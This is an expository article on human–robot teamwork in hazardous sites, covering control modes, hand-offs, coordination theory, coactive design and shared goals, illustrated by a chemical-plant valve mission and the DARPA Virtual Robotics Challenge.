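# How People and Semi-Autonomous Robots Coordinate and Pass Control in Hazardous Environments

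## What it means for people and robots to work together in hazardous places

Human–robot teamwork in hazardous environments means sending a robot into a place too dangerous for people while the people who direct it stay at a safe distance. Such places include burning or contaminated plants, collapsed buildings, tunnels and nuclear sites. The robot's operator is the person who supervises, directs or drives it. A semi-autonomous robot does some parts of the task, such as driving to a marked point, without continuous human input and depends on people for others. Responders sent robots into the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, one of the first widely recognised missions of this kind, and later into the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Research groups have since given their robots a good deal of autonomy, but much less of it has reached the commercial robots that emergency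 services use. A chemical accident in Germany illustrates why.

### The valve at the chemical plant

In late 2024, two weeks after a fire at a chemical plant in a major German industrial region, a damaged reactor turned out to hold a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) recount the response, in which they took part, in *Lessons from the Field*. The people in charge set a safety radius of about 200 m and halted production. They planned to make the gas harmless by feeding an inerting gas into the reactor, which required turning a valve beside it by at least 45 degrees. Sensitive condensate might have formed inside, and if it had, turning the valve could itself cause the explosion.

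A group from the Technical University of Darmstadt operated the ground robot, a tracked machine with an arm, from a raised position outside the radius. While practising on a similar valve in another building, they had found that the robot could reach the valve by propping itself up on its flippers (short movable tracks at its corners), but at some risk of tipping over. The plant's locksmith shop therefore built an arm extension with a loop of metal rope at the tip. The loop would pull the lever round even if the operators' aim was a little off, whereas a rigid gripper has to grasp the lever exactly and follow an exact path.

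Members of the local fire brigade flew two drones. They meant the first to hover indoors and give the ground robot's operators a second view of the arm, but they broke off the flight because its radio signal did not carry far enough into the building. They flew the second outside and used it to read a flowmeter after the valve had opened, which confirmed that the inerting gas was flowing. A member of the plant's crisis team, who knew the building, watched the ground robot's video, confirmed which vessel was the damaged reactor and helped the operators settle on the correct valve.

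The operators drove the robot by hand the whole way. They took about ten minutes to cover the short distance to the reactor, in poor light and around debris. Before the accident, the Darmstadt group had built a sensor box for this robot, with depth cameras, thermal cameras, a laser scanner and computers running the group's own software for search and exploration. The robot went in without the box because it sent its data over Wi-Fi and had no protection against corrosive air, rain or firefighting water. Nobody could set up a Wi-Fi link over that distance in the time available, with brick and steel walls in the way and no access to the building. Only the manufacturer's low-bandwidth radio, relayed by two repeaters on nearby roofs, could cover the range. The operators therefore worked with three camera pictures and a diagram of the robot's joints.

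Lichtenfeld and colleagues argue that having the robot drive itself to chosen points would have helped a great deal, since everyone knew in advance where the reactor was. This is plausible, but nobody tried it, and they develop such software themselves. They also acknowledge that research software is often less reliable than commercial software, and that a failure beside the reactor could have had very serious consequences.

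### Joint activity, interdependence and hand-offs

The mission was a joint activity, meaning work in which each party's actions depend on what the others do, so all must coordinate. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) says that joint activity requires the parties to intend to work together and their work to be interdependent. Two musicians who play the same duet in separate rooms fail the second requirement, as do two authors who each write half a paper and staple the halves together.

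Interdependence means that one team member needs, or is helped by, what another does or knows. Both occurred at the plant. The operators would have liked the indoor drone's second view but managed without it. The employee's knowledge of the building was worth more, because it shortened the job and reduced the risk of opening the wrong valve. The arm's camera could show that the lever had moved, but a reading from the flowmeter on the pipe is stronger evidence that gas is flowing.

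The employee and the operators also needed common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and can rely on each other to share. Once the employee confirmed that the vessel on the screen was the damaged reactor, that fact became part of their common ground.

A hand-off is when control of all or part of a task passes from robot to operator or from operator to robot. The German mission had no hand-offs because the robot never controlled anything. If the automatic driving had worked, there would have been at least one, because the robot would have driven itself to the reactor and the operators would then have taken control of the arm. This would have saved them effort on the way, but when they took over, they would have had to work out how the robot was positioned and what was around it. An operator who has driven the whole way already knows most of that.

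### Control modes, from the joystick to full autonomy

A control mode determines which decisions the robot makes and which the operator makes. In teleoperation, the operator commands the robot's movements directly, as at the chemical plant. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025), a paper first published at a conference in 2023, describes the same Darmstadt group's interface for rescue robots. Its simplest mode is teleoperation with a gamepad, which has one layout for driving and another for the arm. The software gives minimal help, such as calculating how the arm's joints must bend to bring the gripper where the operator wants it.

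*Tele-Traversability* (2026), a survey of how robots judge whether they can cross terrain, treats direct teleoperation and modes that give the robot some control as points on a continuum. In direct teleoperation, the software may colour dangerous terrain on the operator's screen, but the operator can still drive into it. In shared control, the software combines the operator's command with its own at the same moment, which creates a new difficulty because the robot may override a reasonable command. Safeguarded teleoperation lies between these two modes, with the operator driving and the software intervening only to prevent harm.

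Directed autonomy gives the robot more independence. The robot acts by itself while the operator sets tasks, waypoints or priorities. In the narrowest version, the operator sets a single waypoint. In Fabian and von Stryk's interface, for example, the operator marks a spot in a three-dimensional view and the robot finds its own way there. The operator can also mark an object, and the robot moves its arm until the camera on the arm faces it. Operators often use this command to bring the arm into a good starting position and then control the arm manually for the delicate part, so they may change modes several times during a single inspection.

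*MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of different kinds of robots, lets the operator work at three levels. At the mission level, the robots have a list of objectives, called points of interest, which they carry out as tasks. At the task level, the operator sends one robot to a position or starts a prepared movement. At the driver level, the operator teleoperates a robot. The robots act on their own whenever they can and drop to a lower level when they need help. At some points of interest, for example, a robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to give it a suitable position for a measurement.

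A fully autonomous robot works without any input from an operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest in underground search. An operator directed the robots in half of the runs, and the robots searched by themselves in the other half. With an operator, the robots spent 70% of mission time in directed autonomy, 12% in full autonomy and only 1.25% in teleoperation. In one pair of missions, the team with an operator found 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the autonomous robots did, but in another the autonomous robots found 16 objects four minutes sooner. Even in the autonomous runs, each find was reviewed before it was scored, so the mission as a whole still had some human direction.

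These figures are best treated as historical, since they date from 2022 and come from a contest course that involved finding artefacts but no repairs. They are still useful to compare with the chemical plant mission two years later, which was teleoperated throughout.

The difficulty of teleoperation is a practical reason to move along the scale. *ASAP-MO* (2025), a field report on an inspection mission with several robots, says that mastering the teleoperation of a single robot takes years of training, and that people cannot drive a fleet of different robots this way. Its team wanted to know whether one operator, or a small control team, could run an inspection across indoor and outdoor ground with a large and a medium ground vehicle, a robotic arm and a mobile control station.

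### Which modes are in use in 2025 and 2026

Trials from these two years span most of the scale. In April 2026 Dstl, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, described a trial in an empty shopping unit. In the scenario, robots had to find their way through the building and detect, sample and clean up chemical, biological and radiological contamination. One fleet, consisting of a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles, ran on control software from Createc. Dstl describes the vehicles as autonomous and says they can be switched to remote control if required. It does not say how often anyone did this, or for what.

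At the Oldbury nuclear site, also in Britain, the operating company has deliberately chosen plain teleoperation. According to Tomorrow's World Today, a trade outlet, the company is testing robotic arms for handling debris from old fuel elements. Workers now do this job in full protective suits, using long tools over thick walls. The arm copies the movement of the operator's hand, and the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on something. A second project at the site is meant to identify and sort mixed waste automatically, but its tests will not begin until about the middle of 2027.

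Bomb disposal mixes modes of control within one operation. ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025), a post by a British trade body, lists the tasks in a four-day trial. Robot dogs defused bombs, robots opened doors and climbed stairs, and drones detected threats and people. The post describes the detection as autonomous but does not specify how much of the defusing an operator did by hand.

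These few announcements come mostly from the organisations that ran or promoted the trials, and they don't show what is typical. Still, the division of control they suggest is sensible. Robots get more freedom when moving around and looking, where a mistake usually causes delay, while people control the robot directly when it touches something important.

### Three requirements for coordination

Whatever the mode, the parties have to coordinate, and most current thinking about coordination goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. Clark argued in *Using Language* (1996) that people cannot carry out a joint activity without communicating. He and Susan Brennan had earlier argued in *Grounding in communication* (1991) that all collective action builds on common ground, or what the parties share, and that they have to update it moment by moment.

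Klein and colleagues extended this from conversation to teamwork in general. They compared conversation with relay races, driving in traffic and coaching football teams, and identified three requirements: interpredictability, common ground and directability.

**Interpredictability** means that each party can forecast the others' actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long an action will take and how hard it will be. Each party also has a duty to act predictably. In Germany, the operators learned to predict the robot by rehearsing on the substitute valve. They found out how far the arm would reach, and at what point the robot might fall over, before a mistake about either could do any harm.

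**Common ground** has an exact definition in Clark's chapter *Common ground*, from the 1996 book. Suppose that some proposition *p* is to be common ground for a group. There must then be a basis *b*, typically a scene or an event, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that *b* holds.
2. From *b*, everyone can tell that the others have this information too.
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

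Let *p* be "this is the valve to open", and let *b* be the robot's video picture together with the employee's word that this is the one. If the employee and the operator look at one screen side by side, all three conditions hold. Suppose instead that the employee watches a copy of the video in another room, a few seconds behind, and says "that one" over a telephone. Both have the picture and the words, but neither can tell what the other was looking at when the words came. The second condition fails, and the operator may open the wrong valve, believing it to be the right one.

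People establish common ground by looking for a shared basis for it. The definition does not require an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know", which Clark rejects as an account of what people have in their heads because nobody could hold it all. Each person still acts on a private belief about what is common ground, and two people's beliefs can differ without either noticing, which is how they lose a shared understanding.

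**Directability** is the capacity to change deliberately what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues take the concept from Christoffersen and Woods (2002), who paired it with observability in *How to make automated systems team players*. In their account, users must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need. At the plant, people redirected other people when the indoor flight failed and the second drone took on the flowmeter. Machines tend to be harder to redirect. An operator of Fabian and von Stryk's interface can pause a robot's mission, skip a task or return to the previous one, but must halt the mission before making any change that the running behaviour does not directly support.

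*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), a shorter article from the same year, adds a fourth requirement to the list, the Basic Compact. This is an often unspoken agreement to work together, to give up some short-term goals for the sake of common ones, and to tell the others before dropping out. In the longer text, the other three requirements depend on this compact, so the two lists differ more in arrangement than in substance.

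Robots differ most from human teammates in how fully they can enter into the compact. Both texts state that no automation that existed or was foreseeable at the time could fully do so. The researcher William Clancey went further and objected to using the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" for machines at all. He considered "assistant" the accurate term, because a machine only has a job and lacks the projects of its own that a real collaborator has. Klein and colleagues accepted much of this argument but kept the words, because thinking of the machine as a team member leads designers to ask what its human partners need to know.

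The three requirements also seem most useful as questions to ask about a robot system. They do not predict how much faster or safer a mission will be if the system meets them. The theory came from observing people, and its developers warn that conversation is a poor model for work that requires exact timing, a rehearsed plan or a leader's orders, all of which are common in emergencies.

The asymmetry has persisted since 2004. In the interfaces described above, operators give robots positions, task lists and confirmations, and a robot can act on all of these without estimating what its operator has seen or understood. The operator is therefore almost entirely responsible for checking that both have the same information about the situation.

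### What the hazard adds

When coordination fails in an ordinary team, someone can walk over and look. Klein and colleagues open with a senior anaesthetist who returns to an operating room mid-case and catches up by glancing at the monitors and exchanging a few words with the junior colleague. In Germany, nobody could walk over to the robot beside the reactor. If it had tipped over, nobody could have gone in to set it upright, so the team counted a fall as the end of the mission.

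Operators also see little, because cameras have a narrow field of view and convey depth badly, and the environment often makes seeing harder. Dstl lists low light, obstacles and high or hard-to-reach surfaces among the difficulties of working indoors, and adds that drones struggle with indoor air currents and with walls of the same colour. Fabian and von Stryk found that operators driving a robot over rough ground struggle to remember how its flippers are set, so their interface always shows the robot from the side. It also displays the delay and frame rate in the corner of each camera image, because a clear image that is several seconds old can mislead more than a blurred one.

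The link between operator and robot may be slow or fail, which directly affects directability. Fabian and von Stryk put an emergency stop button on the screen but advise against relying on it in critical situations, because the command travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. At the chemical plant, the team fell back on teleoperation because the connection was too poor to carry the data for any other control mode, even though teleoperation depends most on a continuous connection.

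Finally, some errors can't be undone. The operators fixed the extension firmly to the gripper because a dropped tool might have set off the reactor. In other places, damage builds up slowly. *ASAP-MO* describes, as background to its own mission, a hazardous environment where high radiation made keeping the hardware reliable a key challenge. A misunderstanding that two people could fix midway through an ordinary conversation has to be fixed before a robot turns a valve that may detonate. This is why the plant employee's most valuable contribution was to confirm the reactor and the valve before the arm touched anything.

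## Dividing the work between people and robots

Before a robot goes in, somebody has to decide which parts of the job to give it and which to leave to people. Engineers traditionally use function allocation, in which they list the functions the job requires and assign each one to a person or a machine. The method goes back to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, who compared what people do better with what machines do better. Its nickname, MABA-MABA, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".

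### Listing functions and setting a level

For a robot that opens a valve, the list of tasks might include driving to the valve, recognising it and turning it. An engineer might assign the driving and turning to the robot and the recognition to the operator, then place this division of work on a scale of levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced such a scale in 1978 for undersea robots. On the ten-level version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the machine carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

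A single level of automation poorly describes a machine that senses well but decides badly, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises these as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. The same paper cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. A single scale running from human control to machine control cannot represent that combination.

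The case for function allocation is that it is simple and makes responsibility clear. The list is quick to read, and after an accident an investigator can tell from it who was supposed to do what. Regulators care about clear responsibility. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and 13 of them concern who is responsible for which operation. One, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires a system to indicate whether a person or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time. Levels of automation also make designs easy to compare. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) treats each level as a design variant, defined by the actions available to the automation, so that engineers can compare the variants formally.

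A good division of functions can also greatly improve results. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, tested a two-armed robot on a laboratory mock-up of a building façade. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator chose where to drill, brought the drill near and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. Ten novices succeeded in 53% of their drilling attempts by teleoperation and 82% in the semi-autonomous mode. For placing a bracket, the rates were 4% and 81%, largely because the robot took over swinging its arm round to the far side of a plate, which the novices could hardly manage. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 96% of drilling attempts and 97% of bracket placements, but with calibrated targets and no disturbances. When disturbances exceeded what the automatic routine could correct,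 the semi-autonomous mode coped better than the robot alone.

Chen and colleagues summarise each division as a subtask allocation ratio, the share of subtasks that the human controls. The operator controls three of the five drilling subtasks, so the ratio is 0.6. They warn that different divisions can produce the same ratio. There are ten ways, for example, to give an operator three of five subtasks. The ratio also depends on how finely the task is split. Elsewhere in the paper, drilling has only three subtasks, and almost the same division of labour gives a ratio of 0.33.

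### What the list leaves out

The main objection to function allocation is that it leaves out what each party needs from the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes an old remark from organisation theory that taking the assignment problem literally makes coordination problems vanish. Suppose the list assigns recognising the valve to the operator and turning it to the robot. It doesn't specify how the robot will receive the valve's position, how the operator would notice that the robot has the wrong position for the valve, or what the operator could do about it. Chen and colleagues had to settle matters like these separately. In their system, an emergency stop overrides everything, force limits override the operator, and an operator who holds down a grip button overrides the automatic controller.

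Engineers have tried to make the list more flexible by letting the system reassign functions during the job, under names such as adjustable autonomy. This helps when the best performer changes with the situation. Johnson and colleagues, who had built such systems for years, found it hard to determine what to adjust and when, and harder to predict what else the change would affect. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an earlier article by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, argues that function allocation, supervisory control and adjustable autonomy all rely on levels of autonomy as their benchmark. This criticism seems a little too sweeping, since an engineer who starts from a list can add the missing information, though nothing in the list prompts them to.

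Giving each function to whoever does it better is also difficult in practice, because engineers need to know how well people do it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, recall that a 1985 review found a "general weakness of applicability" in these methods because they required large amounts of human performance data that matched the conditions of the new design. Few teams are likely to have such data for a collapsed building they have never seen.

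### An experiment in raising autonomy alone

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when a machine gains autonomy and nothing else changes. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software agent. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent made no mistakes. It reported when it had completed a task and gave no other information.

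Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student ordered each action, such as going to a room or picking up a block. At the second, a single order covered several actions. At the third, the student could name a colour and leave the agent to search for it. At the highest, the student only had to start the agent, which then chose what to look for and deliver.

As autonomy rose, the students found the agent less demanding to work with but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next, and both trends were statistically clear. At the highest level, the agent got in the student's way at doorways far more often than at any other level, and the two partners wasted effort by spending more time holding blocks of the same colour. Most students (63%) chose the third level when asked which team had performed best, and only 17% chose the highest. The agent stood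 idle much less as its autonomy rose, but the amount of work done stayed about the same, so a robot's activity is a poor measure of its usefulness.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). They also report that the highest level of autonomy was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but with four levels, chance alone would produce 75%.

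The experiment therefore supports the claim that autonomy can make a machine harder to follow, but gives much less support to the claim that it slows the team down. It did not test a highly autonomous agent that kept its partner informed, so it cannot show how much improving communication would have helped. It was also a simple game from 2012, with no robot. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests, the most autonomous mode drilled fastest and most accurately. But that robot had the wall to itself, whereas the students and their agents constantly competed for the same rooms and blocks.

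### Coactive design, step by step

Coactive design, a method that Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, starts with what team members need from each other. Capacity means everything a team member needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as battery charge. Interdependence is hard when someone lacks a capacity the job requires and cannot do it without help, as when a robot needs a second lifter to move a beam. It is soft when help would only make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague says "watch your step". Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft interdependence well separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation and have not measured it.

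Meeting one need often creates another. For example, a blind person may need a guide dog to find the way, but then also needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. Designers who add a helpful function to a robot should expect it to create new needs too.

The method goes as follows:

1. Break the job into subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask needs, meaning what somebody must sense, understand, decide and do.
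3. List the possible arrangements of the team, with one party as performer and the others as supporters.
4. Rate how well each party could perform the subtask, and how much each of the others could help.
5. Look for places where one party can make up for another's weakness, or where their abilities overlap, and choose which of these relationships to support.
6. For each chosen relationship, work out who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.
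7. Build something that meets these requirements, then go through the table again, because any new mechanism may alter the other relationships.

The ratings use four colours, which have different meanings for performers and supporters. For a performer, green means it can do the subtask, yellow means it is not fully reliable, orange means it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red means it has none. For a supporter, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the work more reliable, orange means its help is indispensable, and red means it cannot help.

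In the sixth step, the designer turns observability, predictability and directability into design requirements. Observability covers a party's status and its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. Directability includes influence as slight as a warning. All three apply in both directions between people and robots, and the designer should aim for enough of each, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* links these requirements to common ground, because the relationships that the designer chooses to support determine what people and robots need to share.

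In 2001, for example, the engineer Terrence Fong described a robot that could avoid obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive over them. An operator could help with that judgment, but needed to see the obstacle (observability), count on the robot to ask before going on (predictability), and give an answer that changed what it did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the operator's help was optional.

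### Opening a valve in two ways

Suppose a robot has to open a lever valve in a building nobody may enter. It can drive itself to a marked point, and it has a camera on its arm and a force sensor in its wrist. Its software can detect valves but cannot determine which one to open. The operator sees live video from the robot. The ratings here are invented for illustration; a real team would base them on trials with its own robot.

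| Subtask | Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Find a safe route to a spot within reach of the valve | Yellow: misjudges some debris | Yellow: judges whether debris is passable | Yellow: video conveys depth badly | Yellow: stops before a collision |
| Identify | Tell the right valve from its neighbours | Orange: finds valves but cannot choose | Orange: must choose the valve | Yellow: may confuse similar valves | Green: outlines every valve it detects |
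| Reach | Put the gripper on the lever without hitting anything | Yellow: its estimate of the lever's position drifts | Yellow: corrects the estimate | Yellow: struggles to judge distance | Yellow: shows which arm positions are possible |
| Turn | Apply enough force and stop in time | Yellow: cannot tell a stiff lever from a jammed one | Yellow: decides whether to go on | Orange: cannot feel the lever | Orange: must limit the force |
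| Confirm | Establish that the lever has moved and the contents are flowing | Orange: measures only the lever's angle | Orange: must read the flow gauge | Yellow: may misread the gauge on video | Yellow: reports the lever's angle |

The approach is rated yellow throughout, so either party could do it and either could help. Johnson and colleagues recommend supporting both options in such cases, so that the operator can try if the robot fails. But the robot cannot complete the identification without the operator. Even the operator is rated only yellow for that task, which suggests adding columns for somebody who knows the building, as the plant employee did in the German mission.

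The next table follows the same five subtasks through to what the designer has to build, depending on who performs them.

| Subtask | If the robot performs and the operator supports | If the operator performs and the robot supports |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The planned route on a map before the robot moves, and a way to redraw it | Live video, a joystick, and a message that gives the reason whenever the robot stops itself |
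| Identify | A pause in which the robot displays the valves it has found and the operator selects one | Free control of the camera, with outlines around possible valves |
| Reach | A model of the lever laid over the video, which the operator can drag into place, and a preview of the arm's movement | A second view of the arm, and a warning when the robot cannot reach the position that the operator wants |
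| Turn | The intended angle and force limit in advance, a live force reading, and buttons to pause, continue or back off | Resistance in the joystick or a force gauge on the screen, and a signal when the robot limits the force |
| Confirm | A request to check the flow gauge, with an answer that determines whether the robot tries again | The lever's angle beside the picture of the gauge |

When a robot arm has to reach a lever, what the operator needs depends on who moves the arm. If the robot moves it, the operator must be able to see the software's estimate of the lever's position, correct that estimate, and preview the arm's movement. If the operator moves it, the lever is already visible on the video, and the operator has more need to see how close the arm is to the pipes around it. The operator must also be able to predict which commands the robot will refuse.

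The left-hand column therefore leads to a planning screen with previews and chances to intervene, while the right-hand column leads to something more like a driver's cab. A scale of automation would only rank the left-hand arrangement higher, and an engineer could not tell from that ranking that the interface needs a movable model of the lever. The team can also choose the performer row by row, but the interface then needs entries from both columns and a way to pass control between the performers.

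### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The best-known trial of coactive design was the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a larger American competition in disaster robotics. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a humanoid robot called Atlas entirely in simulation. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris; pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a vehicle, drive it and get out again. The teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and the organisers imposed a delay of at least half a second on the connection.

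One team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where several of the method's developers worked. It accepted a penalty for using more of the limited bandwidth to keep its operator involved. Its table for the hose task made some decisions easy. With half a second's delay, an operator can do little to keep a robot balanced, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could recognise the hose at a glance, so the team wrote no software to recognise it.

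The operator still had to give the robot the hose's position by dragging a model of the hose onto the scene. The robot's software used the model to plan its footsteps. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the model slid away from the real hose on the screen. The operator could see this error and dragged the model back 34 times. To move the arms, the operator positioned virtual arms that turned red when a pose was impossible. This method accounted for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. The remaining 1% used the old joint-by-joint control, which the team had kept. Without it, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

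The team's attempts to automate the grasp best show what the table contributed. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it from start to finish. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then had the robot display each step before replaying it, so the operator could see a mistake coming but could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used about ten of these scripts per run in the contest, 50 in all. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed even with the operator's help, though the team recovered from all eight failures.

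IHMC won with 52 points out of a possible 60. The next two teams had 39 and 34, and the ninth had 23. Four of the other leading teams did better than IHMC on speed, bandwidth or both, and IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's.

This is a large margin over 15 runs under common rules, but it is one team's result. The teams differed in skill and software, and their design methods were not randomly assigned. The account comes from the winners, who also developed the method. They do not describe how the other teams designed their interfaces, some of which may have had similar features, and they concede that a creative designer could have arrived at the same features without coactive design. The script example is better evidence than the ranking because the robot and the team stayed the same while the design changed. However, Johnson and colleagues do not say how often the earlier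 versions failed.

The method has stayed in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that IHMC also used it to design its interface for the 2015 finals with real robots, and the thesis bases its own supervision interface on it. But individual ratings go out of date. In 2014 Johnson and colleagues thought software would never recognise the hose as reliably as a person. Chen and colleagues' robot now finds drilled holes by itself, with an average error of about 12 mm, though they warn that it may fail on surfaces unlike those in its training data. IHMC had good reason to leave recognition to the operator, but a team filling in the table today might rate it yellow.

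### Design tools of 2025 and 2026

The interdependence table identifies what the parties need from each other, but it does not show how much work meeting those needs takes or how that work rises and falls during a mission. It also becomes unwieldy with many people and robots. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) try to fill these gaps with a tool that represents the job as a network. The network connects functions, such as planning a path, to the resources they use or produce, such as the planned path. Monitoring and redirecting the robot are also functions in the network, so the designer can see the work of coordinating alongside the other work.

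They tested it on a simulated ground robot in the debris of a nuclear plant. Either the operator or the robot could perform each of three functions: planning the path, locating obstacles and working out the robot's position. For each division, they calculated a score called modularity, which is high when each party's functions connect mainly with one another and low when they depend heavily on the other party's. The best score was 0.082, with the operator either doing all three or leaving only the path planning to the robot. The worst was −0.163, with the operator planning the path and the robot doing the other two. In that division, the operator constantly needs fresh information from the robot to plan the path. Yet many people would choose it from a list of functions, since it gives the thinking to the person and the sensing to the machine.

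IJtsma and Hargis also ran 135 simulations, varying how far ahead the team could see and plan and how old a planned path could get before somebody had to update it. When the team looked further ahead, it could exchange information less often without the robot entering unsafe ground. Both parties in the simulation acted instantly and without mistakes, so a real team would probably need more coordination than the model suggests. Nobody has yet tested whether designers produce better systems with the tool.

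Mavridou and colleagues offer something closer to a checklist, with 361 requirements sorted into 21 types. These types also covered 412 of the 448 requirements in a second collection. Of the requirements they drew from standards and research, 35 concern making the robot's status visible to people, and only five concern giving the robot information about people. Coactive design treats observability as mutual, so a team that relied on existing requirements would probably neglect what the robot needs to know about people. Designers can also combine the older method with the newer one. Mavridou and colleagues map their types of requirement onto Sheridan's ten levels, with levels 1 to 4 as human-led, 5 and 6 as shared, and 7 to 10 as robot-led. A team could use an allocation of this kind to record who has authority, and an interdependence table to work out what the interface must provide.

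Once a team has built its system, it needs to find out whether the two parties really help each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations separate the competence of the team from that of the robot alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes a way to measure cooperation from a record of what each party did. It defines an interdependence as a pair of actions in which one party's action brings about conditions that the other's later action requires:

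add(*a*ⱼ at time *t*) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ at time *t* + *k*), where *i* ≠ *j*

Here "add" stands for the facts an action makes true, and "pre" for the facts that must be true before an action can happen. An interdependence counts as constructive if the object involved ends up in a state the goal requires and the parties are not just passing it back and forth. In the valve example, the operator's choice of a valve would count, because the robot cannot reach for the lever until it has a target. The measure suits hard interdependence better than soft. An operator who watches the robot turn the lever, ready to stop it, and rightly does not intervene would not raise the count.

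## Agreeing on goals and changing them during a mission

A team can divide the work sensibly and still fail because the goal has changed. People usually plan a mission before they know what is inside the building, and the robot may find something that makes the original task pointless or less urgent than another. The operator then has to change the robot's goal. How easily the operator can do this depends on what it means for the robot to share a goal.

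### Three meanings of a shared goal

In the simplest sense, the robot and the operator agree on a goal when they hold the same task description. For example, the operator marks a room on the map and the robot's software stores it as a destination. This is enough until something happens that the description does not cover. If the room is flooded, the robot cannot use the stored destination to decide whether to go round, wait or give up.

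A robot can also share a goal by keeping commitments that others rely on. For example, one robot may have to stay at a junction to relay radio signals while another goes deeper. The first robot's software must keep it in place, or warn the team if it has to leave, but needs no information about what the second robot is looking for.

The most ambitious meaning is that the robot infers what the operator wants without being told. If the operator steers towards a doorway, the software may estimate that the operator wants to see the room behind it, then plan a path inside.

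A robot can do any one of these without the others. It may have a complete and accurate description of its task but abandon the task without warning when its battery runs low. It may also report every setback while pursuing a goal that no longer matters.

### The basic compact

Keeping commitments is central to the basic compact, the often unspoken agreement that joint activity depends on. Klein and colleagues explain it with the example of a two-car convoy, adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going almost as far. If she agrees to lead, she has to slow down and pass up a shorter route that would be harder to follow.

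Now suppose a third person arranges the convoy, and Bob never hears Alice agree to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, and she circles back to look for him. Or he may take one wrong turn, and she concludes that he now knows the way. Both are competent drivers with compatible destinations, but neither knows what the other has agreed to do.

The parties to the compact must therefore do more than share a goal. They must warn each other before they drop out, repair misunderstandings, acknowledge signals and say how they have understood them. Klein and colleagues add that the compact needs constant renewal and can be weak, and that some teams simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complex coordination. Simplifying plans seems sensible for a robot team with a new operator.

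In some systems of cooperating programs, each program holds an explicit model of the team's shared intentions, and a general rule makes it notify the others when it can no longer do its part. Programmers then need to write fewer special rules for individual failures. But the general rule only works for failures that the software can detect. For example, a robot that is driving in circles because its position estimate is wrong may keep reporting that it is searching.

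### Stating a goal so that a robot can adapt

People also need to know what a task is for. Klein and colleagues describe a request that went wrong. Gary had run a programme in Scotland and wanted a colleague to repeat it in Vienna, with Veronica handling the materials. The researchers doubt that having Veronica report back would have exposed the problem, since she would probably have mentioned a particular file only if she was already unsure about it. Gary could best have prevented the mistake by explaining his overall aim.

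A robot needs the reason in a form its software can use. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) sorts an operator's intent in search and rescue into six levels. The top two cover why to act: the kind of situation, and what the operator wants to achieve in it. The middle two cover what to do: the trade-offs between objectives, and general plans such as a search pattern. The bottom two cover how to do it, down to steering and braking. If an operator sends only a waypoint, the robot has no upper levels to use when the waypoint turns out to be unreachable.

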